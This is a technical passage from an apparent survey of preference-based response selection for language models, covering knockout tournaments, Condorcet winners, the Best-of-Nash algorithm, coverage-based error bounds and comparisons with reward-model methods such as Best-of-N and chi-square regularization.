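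If one response beats all the others according to the comparator, it wins every match and therefore the knockout. If there is no such response, the winner still comes from the Smith set, because only another member of that set can eliminate a member. Within a cycle, however, the bracket decides. With A, B and C, two responses play first and the third waits. Whichever response waits wins the tournament:

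- If A waits, B beats C and then loses to A.
- If B waits, C beats A and then loses to B.
- If C waits, A beats B and then loses to C.

So a random bracket returns each response a third of the time, and A wins 57% of comparisons against that mixture. With a fixed bracket, the knockout always returns the same response, which loses to one of the others by at least 60 to 40.

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, ran knockout tournaments among eight candidate solutions per problem, mostly for mathematics, science and chess problems. Five language-model verifiers voted on each match, each judging one aspect, such as logical soundness, in both presentation orders. Scores varied only slightly across five random brackets per problem, partly because most problems had several correct candidates, so an unlucky draw for one did little harm. The bracket could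 matter more in a search for the single most preferred answer, because no other candidate can replace it if it is eliminated.

Individual verifiers were transitive on 89–98% of triples, but the majority vote that decides a match can form cycles even when each verifier is transitive, as in the earlier example of clarity, depth and tone.

Wrong verdicts are a more immediate danger, because a single one eliminates a response for good. In matches between a correct and an incorrect solution, the verifiers' majority vote picked the correct one 78–92% of the time. A lone correct solution among 64 has to win six such matches, so if errors were independent, it would survive 23–62% of the time.

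For a given budget, having the comparator judge separate aspects of an answer can help more than repeating one general question. Guan and Du tested selection among GPT-5.2's answers to problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. Accuracy was 66.7% with a single general verdict per match, 69.3% with a majority of five general verdicts, and 82.7% with the five aspect verifiers, which used the same number of verdicts as the majority vote.

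The rounds of a knockout also have to run in sequence, and 64 responses need six rounds, whereas all 2,016 pairwise comparisons can run at once. A good scorer may make both methods unnecessary. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a grader scoring each proof separately did better than both knockout and all-pairs selection at every sample size, although all-pairs selection might have continued to improve beyond 16 candidates.

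### Checking for a Condorcet winner first

A knockout can also serve as the first stage of Best-of-Nash. With 64 responses, the knockout takes 63 comparisons, and the champion beats six opponents. Comparing it with the remaining 57 brings the total to 120. If it beats them all, it is the Condorcet winner, and always returning it is the exact equilibrium of the sampled game. A Condorcet winner would have won the knockout, so if the champion loses to any of the 57, there is no Condorcet winner and the algorithm has to query the other 1,896 pairs.

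At the 73.8% rate of Condorcet winners that Hosseini and colleagues found, the two-stage procedure would need about 617 comparisons on average instead of 2,016, and it would return the same policy as Best-of-Nash. (Exact ties would need separate handling.)

This count assumes that the comparator returns a probability and gives the same answer every time. If each query returns one noisy verdict, for example from a single person, close contests need many queries. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) studies this case, assuming that a Condorcet winner W exists. Confirming a win rate of one half plus $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ verdicts, so if W beats another response X only 51% of the time, comparing that pair alone takes about 10,000.

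Their algorithm can avoid the close contest by showing that X loses to some other response, which rules X out as the winner. If a response Z beats X 80% of the time, about 11 verdicts on that pair are enough, up to constants and a factor that depends on the required confidence. The algorithm first has to find Z, which takes on the order of 700 verdicts among 64 candidates. Saad and colleagues prove that this trade-off between searching and confirming is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors. Their guarantee does not cover samples without a Condorcet winner.

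### Reading only part of the matrix

When preferences do form a cycle, randomized methods known since 1995 can still approximate the equilibrium without reading every entry. In one simple version, the algorithm draws a single opponent from its current policy in each round and compares every other response with that opponent. The results of these $N - 1$ comparisons replace the exact win rates in the weight update, and the noise in individual rounds averages out.

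The price is a stronger dependence on accuracy. *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries* (2013) gives a bound, due to Goldberg and Roth, on the order of

$$\frac{N \log N}{\text{accuracy}^2}$$

queries. At $N = 64$ and an accuracy of 0.1 this is about 27,000, more than ten times the number of pairs. An algorithm that remembers its answers would never pay for more than 2,016, but it would have no guaranteed saving either. Ignoring constants, the bound falls below $N(N-1)/2$ only at around 1,500 responses.

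Exact methods can save queries when few responses have positive weight in any equilibrium. The algorithm in *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) reads about $N k^5$ entries, up to logarithmic factors, where $k$ is the number of responses that do. For a three-response cycle among 64 samples, this is already more than 15,000. The paper also cites a proof that any exact algorithm must read on the order of $N^2$ entries for some matrices in which every response has positive weight at equilibrium.

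A faster solver still needs all 2,016 comparisons, because each step multiplies the whole payoff matrix by a vector. Nash Mirror Descent does one such multiplication per round. In *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity*, Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2026) reduce the number of multiplications from roughly 1/accuracy, the rate for optimistic mirror descent, to roughly $1/\text{accuracy}^{2/3}$, which matches the known lower bound for deterministic methods. At an accuracy of 0.001, the difference is a factor of ten before constants and logarithms. However, Karmarkar and colleagues note that their result does not immediately give a shorter running time.

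### Average and last policies

In fine-tuning, each $\pi_t$ is a separate language model. To sample from the average of 89 such policies, a developer would have to keep all 89 and pick one at random for each response. With 8 billion parameters each, at two bytes per parameter, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes. Averaging their parameters into one model does not help, because that model does not produce the average of their output distributions. Liu and colleagues know of no one who has served such a mixture of language models.

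Fine-tuning methods therefore usually keep the last policy, even where the theory covers only the average. For example, Zhang and colleagues use the same two-step update as Nash Mirror Descent. They prove that the average policy's duality gap shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, compared with $1/\sqrt{T}$ for ordinary mirror descent, so reducing the gap tenfold takes ten times as many rounds instead of a hundred times as many. But their implementation outputs the last policy, which they acknowledge may not converge in their game.

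Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, describe how the average policy in ordinary mirror descent approaches the equilibrium while the individual policies keep circling it. In the running example, growth in A favours C, growth in C favours B, and growth in B favours A. With $\beta = 2$, one circuit takes well over 100 rounds. Near the equilibrium, the ordinary update drifts outward by about 0.1% per round, and the two-step update drifts inward at about the same rate. The last policy of Nash Mirror Descent therefore converges in this example, but halving its distance from the equilibrium takes more than 500 rounds.

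*Magnetic Preference Optimization* adds a penalty that pulls each new policy towards a fixed one, the "magnet". The last policy then converges exponentially fast, but to the equilibrium of a regularized game rather than the original one. A stronger pull speeds up convergence but moves the regularized equilibrium further from the original. Periodically replacing the magnet with the latest policy brings the sequence to the original equilibrium. In practice, Wang and colleagues do this after a fixed number of steps, because it is hard to tell when training has reached a regularized equilibrium. COMAL updates its reference policy in the same way. In a synthetic game with three responses, COMAL was the only method Liu and colleagues tested whose last policy reached the equilibrium.

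Over 64 sampled responses, the average policy is a list of 64 weights, and the algorithm only has to add each new policy to a running sum. The updates are also exact because the comparison matrix gives every response's win rate against the current policy. In fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues have to approximate the same update by training on a limited set of sampled comparisons.

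## What the guarantee says and when it applies

Best-of-Nash uses only $N$ sampled responses and the comparator's estimates $\hat P$, but the duality gap is defined using all possible responses and people's true preferences $P^*$. Hosseini and colleagues bound this full gap in terms of the comparator's accuracy and how likely the reference policy is to produce each possible response.

### Oracle error

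To measure the comparator's accuracy, they draw two responses independently from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and average the squared difference between the estimated and the true preference:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}},\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat P(y \succ y') - P^*(y \succ y'))^2\big].$$

The oracle error $\varepsilon$ is the square root of this average. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the comparator is typically off by about five percentage points. Because the pairs come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, even a large mistake about responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rarely produces barely changes $\varepsilon$.

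Such a mistake can still do a lot of damage. In the running example, let the reference policy return A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Suppose the comparator's estimates are correct for both pairs that involve C, but it puts the share of people who prefer A to B at 49% instead of the true 80%. Two draws from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ consist of A and B only 2% of the time, so $\varepsilon = \sqrt{0.02 \times 0.31^2} \approx 0.044$. But B now appears to beat both A and C, so Best-of-Nash returns B whenever the sample contains all three. Always returning B has a true duality gap of 0.60.

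### Coverage

The coverage of a policy $\pi$ is the average ratio between its probabilities and those of the reference policy:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Despite the name, high coverage is undesirable, because it means that $\pi$ relies on responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ seldom produces. In the example, coverage is 1 for the reference policy, 1.25 for the policy that always returns C, 1.70 for the Nash policy, and 10 for the policy that always returns A.

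Coverage is one plus the chi-square divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Expanding the square shows why:

$$\chi^2(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2 = C^\pi - 2 + 1 = C^\pi - 1.$$

So coverage is never below 1, and it equals 1 only for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ itself. (Huang and colleagues use a version of the divergence that is half as large.) The universal coverage $C_{\text{uni}}$ is the largest coverage of any policy.

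### The two bounds

For any prompt, Best-of-Nash satisfies

$$\mathrm{DualGap} \le 3\,\varepsilon\, C_{\text{uni}} \qquad \text{if} \quad N \ge 4 \log(2/\varepsilon)\, C_{\text{uni}},$$

where the logarithm is natural. A solver that misses the equilibrium slightly adds twice its error to the bound. Nash Mirror Descent with $\beta = 2$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{DualGap} \le 5\,\varepsilon\, C_{\text{uni}}$$

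under the same condition on $N$, after $T = \lceil (2 \log N + 1/2)/(\varepsilon\, C_{\text{uni}}) \rceil$ rounds.

In the running example, $C_{\text{uni}}$ is 10. With an oracle error of 0.01, the condition requires 212 samples, and Best-of-Nash then has a gap of at most 0.30. Nash Mirror Descent has a gap of at most 0.50 after 113 rounds. A more accurate comparator, with an error of 0.001, requires 305 samples because the bound is ten times smaller, so the sample must be less likely to miss a response that matters.

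### How the proof works

Fix one sample $S$, let $\pi_S$ be the policy that Best-of-Nash computes from it, and let $y^*$ be the response with the highest true win rate against $\pi_S$. The gap of $\pi_S$ is $2P^*(y^* \succ \pi_S) - 1$, so bounding the gap means showing that this win rate is not far above one half. No sampled response has a win rate above one half against $\pi_S$ under $\hat P$, because $\pi_S$ is an equilibrium. But $y^*$ may lie outside the sample, and its win rate under $\hat P$ may differ from its true win rate.

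To deal with a challenger outside the sample, Hosseini and colleagues introduce a hypothetical policy $\pi_R$ that imitates it using only sampled responses. The imitation uses rejection sampling, a method due to von Neumann for turning draws from one distribution into draws from another. It goes through the samples in turn and accepts each response $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

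where $\pi$ is the target policy and $M$ is at least as large as every ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. An accepted response has exactly the target distribution. If the procedure accepts nothing, it returns the last sample. Nobody runs this procedure, because it would require knowing the strongest challenger, but the proof only needs it to exist.

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, calculated how many draws such an imitation needs. If the chi-square divergence of the target is $D$, then $D/\delta$ draws are enough, up to logarithmic factors, to imitate it within a total variation distance of $\delta$. (This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.) They also prove that no other way of choosing among the draws does substantially better in general.

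The target in this proof is a policy that always returns $y^*$. Rejection sampling accepts only copies of $y^*$, so the imitation succeeds only if the sample contains $y^*$. Because $y^*$ depends on the sample, the proof must sum the probability of failure over all possible responses. With the required $N$, the average total variation distance between $\pi_R$ and the challenger is at most $\varepsilon^2 C_{\text{uni}}/4$.

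The equilibrium property now applies. The imitation returns only sampled responses, so $\hat P(\pi_R \succ \pi_S) \le 1/2$.

What remains is the difference between $\hat P$ and $P^*$ on the pairs that $\pi_R$ and $\pi_S$ produce. The oracle error describes pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the proof re-weights them:

$$\big|P^*(\pi_R \succ \pi_S) - \hat P(\pi_R \succ \pi_S)\big| \le \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_R(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \cdot \frac{\pi_S(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} \cdot \big|P^*(y \succ y') - \hat P(y \succ y')\big|\right].$$

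By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares. The root mean square of the last factor is $\varepsilon$, and those of the two ratios are the square roots of the two policies' coverages. The right side is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{C^{\pi_R}\, C^{\pi_S}}\;\varepsilon \;\le\; C_{\text{uni}}\,\varepsilon.$$

Each player contributes a factor of up to $\sqrt{C_{\text{uni}}}$, because either of them may favour responses on which the comparator has seldom been tested.

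Together, these bounds show that the challenger's average win rate is at most $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon C_{\text{uni}} + \tfrac12 \varepsilon^2 C_{\text{uni}}$. Doubling this and subtracting one gives $2\varepsilon C_{\text{uni}} + \varepsilon^2 C_{\text{uni}}$, which is at most $3\varepsilon C_{\text{uni}}$ because $\varepsilon \le 1$. When Nash Mirror Descent stops, a sampled response may have a win rate of up to $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon C_{\text{uni}}$ under $\hat P$. This adds $2\varepsilon C_{\text{uni}}$ to the gap and raises the constant from 3 to 5.

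### Universal coverage depends on the rarest response

The definition of $C_{\text{uni}}$ has a simple solution. No policy gives a response a probability above 1, so

$$C^\pi = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{1}{\min_{z} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)} = \frac{1}{\min_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}.$$

A policy that always returns the rarest response attains this value, so universal coverage $C_{\text{uni}}$ is exactly one divided by the smallest reference probability. If there are $K$ possible responses, the smallest probability is at most $1/K$, so $C_{\text{uni}}$ is at least $K$. Hosseini and colleagues use both facts as inequalities in a lemma.

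This changes how to read the condition on $N$. The chance that $N$ draws miss a given response is at most $e^{-N/C_{\text{uni}}}$, and there are at most $C_{\text{uni}}$ responses. With the required $N$, the expected number of missing responses is then at most

$$C_{\text{uni}}\, e^{-4\log(2/\varepsilon)} = \frac{C_{\text{uni}}\,\varepsilon^4}{16}.$$

A duality gap never exceeds 1, so the Best-of-Nash bound is informative only if $\varepsilon C_{\text{uni}} < 1/3$. Then the expected number of responses missing from the sample is below $1/(1296\, C_{\text{uni}}^3)$, which is less than one in a million for $C_{\text{uni}} = 10$. So when the bound is informative and $C_{\text{uni}} \ge 10$, the sample almost certainly contains every response the model can give, and the theorem is almost entirely about solving the full game with an imperfect comparator rather than choosing from a limited sample.

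### From 100 responses to 50 tokens

Suppose a prompt has 100 equally likely responses, so $C_{\text{uni}} = 100$. The bound is $300\,\varepsilon$, which is informative only if the oracle error is below a third of a percentage point. Polling people to that accuracy would take about 22,500 judgments per pair. The condition on $N$ requires at least 2,559 samples, although seeing all 100 responses takes only about 519 draws on average.

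The factor of 100 allows for the worst case, where all of the error is on a single pair. If the comparator were off by the same small amount on every pair, the gap would be at most $2\varepsilon$, regardless of coverage.

Real prompts allow far more than 100 responses. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{250}$ sequences of 50 tokens, and a language model ordinarily assigns each a positive probability. Many systems cut off the least likely tokens at each step, which makes most sequences impossible, but $C_{\text{uni}}$ is then infinite if any of these impossible sequences counts as a challenger. On the most favourable reading, the game includes only responses that the truncated model can produce.

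The branching factors measured in *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) give an idea of how many responses remain. The branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, or roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. A model that always chose among three equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 3. Raising the branching factor to the power of the response length gives an effective number of responses. This cannot exceed the true number, so it is also a lower bound on $C_{\text{uni}}$.

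Yang and colleagues measured a branching factor of 2.35 in story writing for a supervised fine-tuned model. That model comes from the training pipeline that Hosseini and colleagues cite for their main base model. Yang and colleagues sampled more conservatively on science and mathematics questions, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a factor of 1.31. The table applies these averages to answers of 50 tokens. This extrapolation is rough, and probably too low for longer outputs cut to 50 tokens, because the factor tends to fall as a text goes on.

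| Case | $C_{\text{uni}}$ | Oracle error must be below | Samples needed at that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| running example | 10 | 0.033 | 164 |
| 100 equally likely responses | 100 | 0.0033 | 2,559 |
| 50 tokens, branching factor 1.31 | at least 730,000 | 0.0000005 | 45 million |
| 50 tokens, branching factor 2.35 | at least $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ | $9 \times 10^{-20}$ | $6 \times 10^{20}$ |

Further fine-tuning on preferences barely helps. In the same pipeline, it lowered the factor from 2.35 to 2.17, which still leaves about $7 \times 10^{16}$ effective responses.

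The main experiments used $N = 64$. At that sample size, an informative bound and the condition on $N$ can hold together only if the model has at most four possible responses to the prompt. The theorem therefore cannot explain results on summaries or open-ended instructions.

For Nash Mirror Descent, the prescribed number of rounds falls as $\varepsilon C_{\text{uni}}$ rises, and is one once this product exceeds $2 \log N + 1/2$. The algorithm then outputs its starting weights, so the user receives an unselected sample. With $C_{\text{uni}} = 730{,}000$ and an oracle error of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the product is 36,500. The theorem still holds in this case because its bound is far above 1, which any policy satisfies.

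A bound above 1 does not imply a poor policy either. In the running example, the comparator from the earlier section that reported only the winner of each pair has an oracle error of about 0.20 and a bound of about 6, but the true gap is 0.13. The comparator that misjudged A against B has a smaller error of 0.044 and a bound of 1.3, but a true gap of 0.60. The true gap depends on whether the errors fall on pairs that decide the equilibrium, which $\varepsilon$ does not measure.

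### Weaker coverage conditions

The idea of universal coverage comes from research on learning equilibria from a fixed record of past play. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, show that it is not enough for the record to cover only the equilibrium strategies. They construct two games that have the same payoffs for three of four pairs of moves but different equilibria because of the fourth. If the record lacks that pair, no amount of data can reveal which game the players are in.

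It is enough, however, to cover every pair in which at least one player follows the equilibrium strategy. Cui and Du prove that no weaker condition works in general. $C_{\text{uni}}$ corresponds to the stronger requirement of covering all pairs.

Their condition would correspond to replacing the returned policy's coverage with the Nash policy's in the Cauchy–Schwarz step. In the running example, the factor would fall from 10 to $\sqrt{1.70 \times 10} \approx 4.1$. But their guarantee is for an algorithm that uses deliberately pessimistic estimates for both players, which Best-of-Nash does not. Hosseini and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to $\varepsilon C_{\text{uni}}$, so no algorithm can do better on every problem with a given error and coverage.

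Even with the smaller factor, the challenger can be any response, including the rarest. For the 50-token story, $\sqrt{C_{\text{uni}}}$ alone is about two billion.

### Grouping equivalent responses

Most of those $10^{18}$ texts differ only in wording, so an obvious remedy is to count answers instead of strings. This would remove a lot of repetition. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) took 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured their similarity with sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The average similarity between responses to the same prompt typically exceeded 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses paired at random across prompts.

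*NoveltyBench* (2025) defines two responses as equivalent unless a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. It trains a classifier on human annotations to group responses by this definition. *MemBubble* (2026) uses the same definition with a language model as the judge, and the judge's instructions give style, tone and length as examples of trivial differences.

Those differences can affect which response people prefer. For example, in the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues, evaluators usually preferred summaries that annotators had improved by shortening them. In the preference game, two responses are interchangeable only if people choose one as often as the other over any given alternative. The comparator must also treat them alike. If it overrates one wording of an answer, selection will favour that wording.

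If a grouping meets these conditions, the proof works with groups in place of responses, and $C_{\text{uni}}$ becomes one divided by the probability of the rarest group. This can be large even when there are few groups. If there are ten groups and the rarest has a probability of 1%, $C_{\text{uni}}$ is 100, as it was for 100 equally likely responses.

Data on metaphors suggest that such a tail is common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) sorted 750 responses by the image they used and found a river in 80.5% of them. It still counted 78 different images after excluding one model that had brainstormed long lists. These responses came from several models, and many contained more than one image, so the figures do not translate directly into $C_{\text{uni}}$ for one policy. Still, if a group appeared once in 750 responses, $C_{\text{uni}}$ would be about 750 and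 the oracle error would have to be below 0.0005.

A developer could instead ignore rare challengers and consider only groups with a probability of at least 5%. A sample of 64 includes a response from any given group of that size with a probability of at least 96%. This makes the sampling requirement realistic, but the returned policy may still choose a rare response that the comparator overrates.

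Existing coverage conditions compare $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with some other policy. In a related open question, Hanneke and colleagues ask whether a few parameters describing the reference policy and the desired accuracy could replace these conditions for learning from preferences.

### What holds for a realistic sample

The Cauchy–Schwarz step treats the sample as fixed. If a policy returns a one-in-a-million response, the resulting bound includes a density ratio of a million, even though samples of 64 almost never contain that response. Averaging over samples before bounding the ratio avoids this. Huang and colleagues do so for Best-of-N and show that selecting one of $N$ draws makes no response more than $N$ times as probable as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

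The same idea extends to the preference game if the challenger also has to come from the sample. The result below is a derivation from these ingredients, and Hosseini and colleagues do not state it as a theorem. Let $d_{ij}$ be the absolute difference between $\hat P$ and $P^*$ for the sampled pair $y_i$ and $y_j$. Since $\pi_S$ is an equilibrium under $\hat P$, every sampled challenger satisfies

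$$P^*(y_i \succ \pi_S) \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \sum_j \pi_S(y_j)\, d_{ij} \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \sqrt{\sum_{k \ne l} d_{kl}^2}.$$

The last step holds because a weighted average of errors is at most the largest error, and the largest error is at most the root of the sum of all the squares. There are $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs in the sum. Each consists of two independent draws from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so its squared error averages $\varepsilon^2$. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, which gives

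$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\max_i P^*(y_i \succ \pi_S)\Big] \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \sqrt{N(N-1)}\;\varepsilon \;<\; \tfrac12 + N\varepsilon.$$

The average gap against challengers from the same sample is therefore below $2N\varepsilon$. (Counting each pair once instead of twice lowers the constant from 2 to about 1.4.) This bound does not involve $C_{\text{uni}}$ and requires no minimum sample size.

However, the bound grows linearly with $N$. With an oracle error of 0.02, it is 0.32 for 8 samples, 0.64 for 16 and 2.56 for 64. At 64 samples, the bound is informative only if the error is below 0.008. More samples mean more pairs, and a larger chance that the comparator is badly wrong about one that matters. This is the pairwise version of reward overoptimization. A reward model can be wrong about only $N$ scores, so the corresponding term for Best-of-N grows as $\sqrt N$.

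How serious this is depends on how the comparator's errors are distributed. If they were independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest error among the 2,016 pairs in a sample of 64 would be about 0.18. The gap within the sample would then be at most about 0.36, whereas $2N\varepsilon$ is 6.4. The larger figure also covers a comparator that is almost always right but occasionally very wrong, which can have the same $\varepsilon$ because $\varepsilon$ is an average.

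A bound on the full gap must also account for responses outside the sample. This adds the probability that the strongest challenger is not in the sample, which is close to one for long answers.

More can be guaranteed for typical outside responses. Suppose one extra response is drawn, and the game among all $N + 1$ responses has a single equilibrium under $\hat P$, with positive weight on $k$ of them. Removing a response with zero weight leaves the equilibrium unchanged, and that response wins at most half the time against it. The extra response is equally likely to be any of the $N + 1$, so the probability that a new draw beats the policy more than half the time, according to the comparator, is at most the average of $k/(N+1)$. For $N = 64$, this is 1.5% if one response always beats all the others, and 4.6% if the equilibrium is always a three-response cycle. Responses that beat the policy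 more than half the time are then rare among the model's own responses, but the duality gap depends on the strongest one, however rare it is.

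## The lower bound, and the comparison with reward-based alignment

The bound for Best-of-Nash grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\, C_{\text{uni}}$, and Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The best possible rate with a reward model grows only with the square root of coverage, so they conclude that alignment with general preferences is "fundamentally harder". Their lower bound is correct, but most of the contrast comes from how the two theories measure error and success, and a smaller part comes from general preferences themselves.

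### Two worlds with the same comparator

Suppose a prompt has $K$ possible responses and the reference policy returns each with probability $1/K$, so that $C_{\text{uni}} = K$. According to the comparator, $y_1$ beats every other response by a small margin $\delta$ and the others all tie. The true preferences are those of world A or world B:

| Comparison | Comparator | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
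| $y_1$ against $y_2$ | $\tfrac12 + \delta$ | $\tfrac12 + 3\delta$ | $\tfrac12 - \delta$ |
| $y_1$ against any other response | $\tfrac12 + \delta$ | $\tfrac12 + \delta$ | $\tfrac12 + \delta$ |
| any pair without $y_1$ | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ |

In both worlds the comparator is off by $2\delta$ on one pair and right about everything else. That pair makes up 2 of the $K^2$ ordered pairs, so

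$$\varepsilon^2 = \frac{2\,(2\delta)^2}{K^2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \delta = \frac{\varepsilon K}{2\sqrt2}.$$

With $K = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\delta$ is about 0.035. The comparator's estimate of the share of people who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is 53.5%, and the true share is either 60.6% or 46.5%.

A method gets the same answers from the comparator in both worlds, so it must return the same policy in both. Let $p$ be the probability that this policy returns $y_1$. In world A, $y_1$ beats everything else by at least $\delta$, so its win rate against the policy is at least $\tfrac12 + (1-p)\delta$ and the duality gap is at least $2(1-p)\delta$. In world B, $y_2$ beats $y_1$ and ties with the rest, so the gap is at least $2p\delta$. These two numbers add up to $2\delta$, so at least one of them is $\delta$ or more:

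$$\mathrm{DualGap} \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon\, C_{\text{uni}}}{2\sqrt2} \quad \text{in one of the two worlds.}$$

Drawing more samples doesn't help. Best-of-Nash always returns $y_1$ once the sample contains it, which gives a gap of zero in world A and 0.071 in world B. The best hedge is to return $y_1$ half the time and one of $y_3, \dots, y_K$ otherwise, for a gap of 0.035 in both worlds.

Hedging hurts performance here because $y_1$ appears to be ahead. If the comparator reported ties everywhere, a method could return all $K$ responses equally often, and an error on any one pair would change a challenger's win rate by only $1/K$ of the error's size.

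### The rate for rewards

Huang and colleagues study the corresponding problem for a reward model. Their error $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is the root mean squared difference between estimated and true rewards on responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For any method, they prove, there are problems in which the regret (the shortfall in true expected reward) against a comparison policy $\pi_c$ is at least

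$$\tfrac14 \sqrt{C^{\pi_c}}\;\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}.$$

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the reward model gives the same score to $K$ equally likely responses, but one of them is really better than the others by $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt K$. The method can't identify the better response from the scores, and it must return at least one of the $K$ responses with probability at most $1/K$. If that response is the better one, the method falls short of a comparison policy that always returns it by almost $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt K$. This comparison policy has coverage $K$.

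Best-of-N doesn't always reach this rate. Leaving out logarithms and the range of the rewards, Huang and colleagues bound its regret by

$$\frac{C^{\pi_c}}{N} + \sqrt N\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}.$$

The first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as one from $\pi_c$. The second term is due to overoptimization. A response with probability $1/N$ appears in at least 63% of samples of size $N$, and the reward model can overrate it by as much as $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ if it is accurate on every other response.

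The best $N$ balances the two terms and gives a regret of order $(C^{\pi_c}\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2)^{1/3}$. With coverage near 1 and an error of 0.001, the regret is about 0.01, ten times the optimal rate. A better proof could not close this gap, because for every $N$ there is a problem on which Best-of-N has regret at least of order $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^{2/3}$, up to logarithms.

The shortfall disappears if $\pi_c$ always returns the same response. More generally, if $\pi_c$ makes no response more than $C_\infty$ times as probable as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, a well-chosen $N$ gives a regret of order $\sqrt{C_\infty}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, up to a logarithm. $C_\infty$ equals the ordinary coverage for a policy that always returns one response, but it can be much larger for other policies. For example, a policy that copies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ 99.9% of the time and otherwise returns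 a response that has a one-in-a-million probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has a coverage of about 2 but a $C_\infty$ of about 1,000.

### The chi-square remedy

To reach the optimal rate in general, Huang and colleagues maximize the expected score minus $\beta$ times the chi-square divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (in their half-size version). The solution is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\Big),$$

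where the cutoff $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below the cutoff get nothing, and above it the boost grows in a straight line with the score. The algorithm estimates $\lambda$ from one batch of samples and uses rejection sampling on a second batch to draw from this distribution.

The penalty works because coverage also controls how much a policy can suffer from errors in the reward model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on responses from any policy $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. A policy that relies on rare responses could therefore owe a large part of its score to error, and the penalty charges it for this in advance. The regret is at most of order

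$$\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} + \beta\, C^{\pi_c} + \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{\beta},$$

and $\beta = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}/\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}}$ makes all three terms equal. The number of samples doesn't appear, so once there are enough of them, drawing more can't push the regret above this bound. A KL penalty gives no such protection in general, because its boost grows exponentially with the score.

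The same chi-square penalty also helps in fine-tuning. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) compares it with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method for fine-tuning on preference pairs, on a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model. With weak regularization and four passes over the data, the chi-square version won 51.6% of comparisons with a baseline, while DPO won 0.5%. At the standard settings, the two were about equal.

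### Win rate against a fixed opponent

Sriraman and Block judge Best-of-N more favourably because their objective is win rate against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where a true reward decides each comparison. Their error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is the average disagreement between the estimated and true outcomes for two draws from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, counting a reversed outcome as 1 and a tie mistaken for a win as one half.

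Up to logarithms, the shortfall of Best-of-N compared with $\pi_c$ is then at most

$$N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \sum_y \max\big(0,\; \pi_c(y) - N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big).$$

The sum is the part of $\pi_c$ that $N$ samples can't reproduce. A matching lower bound shows that a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithm. The bound assumes that no single response has positive probability, which is an idealization of long texts. Best-of-N does better here than it does for expected reward because a win rate can't depend much on a few rare responses with huge rewards. The lower bounds for expected reward rely on such responses.

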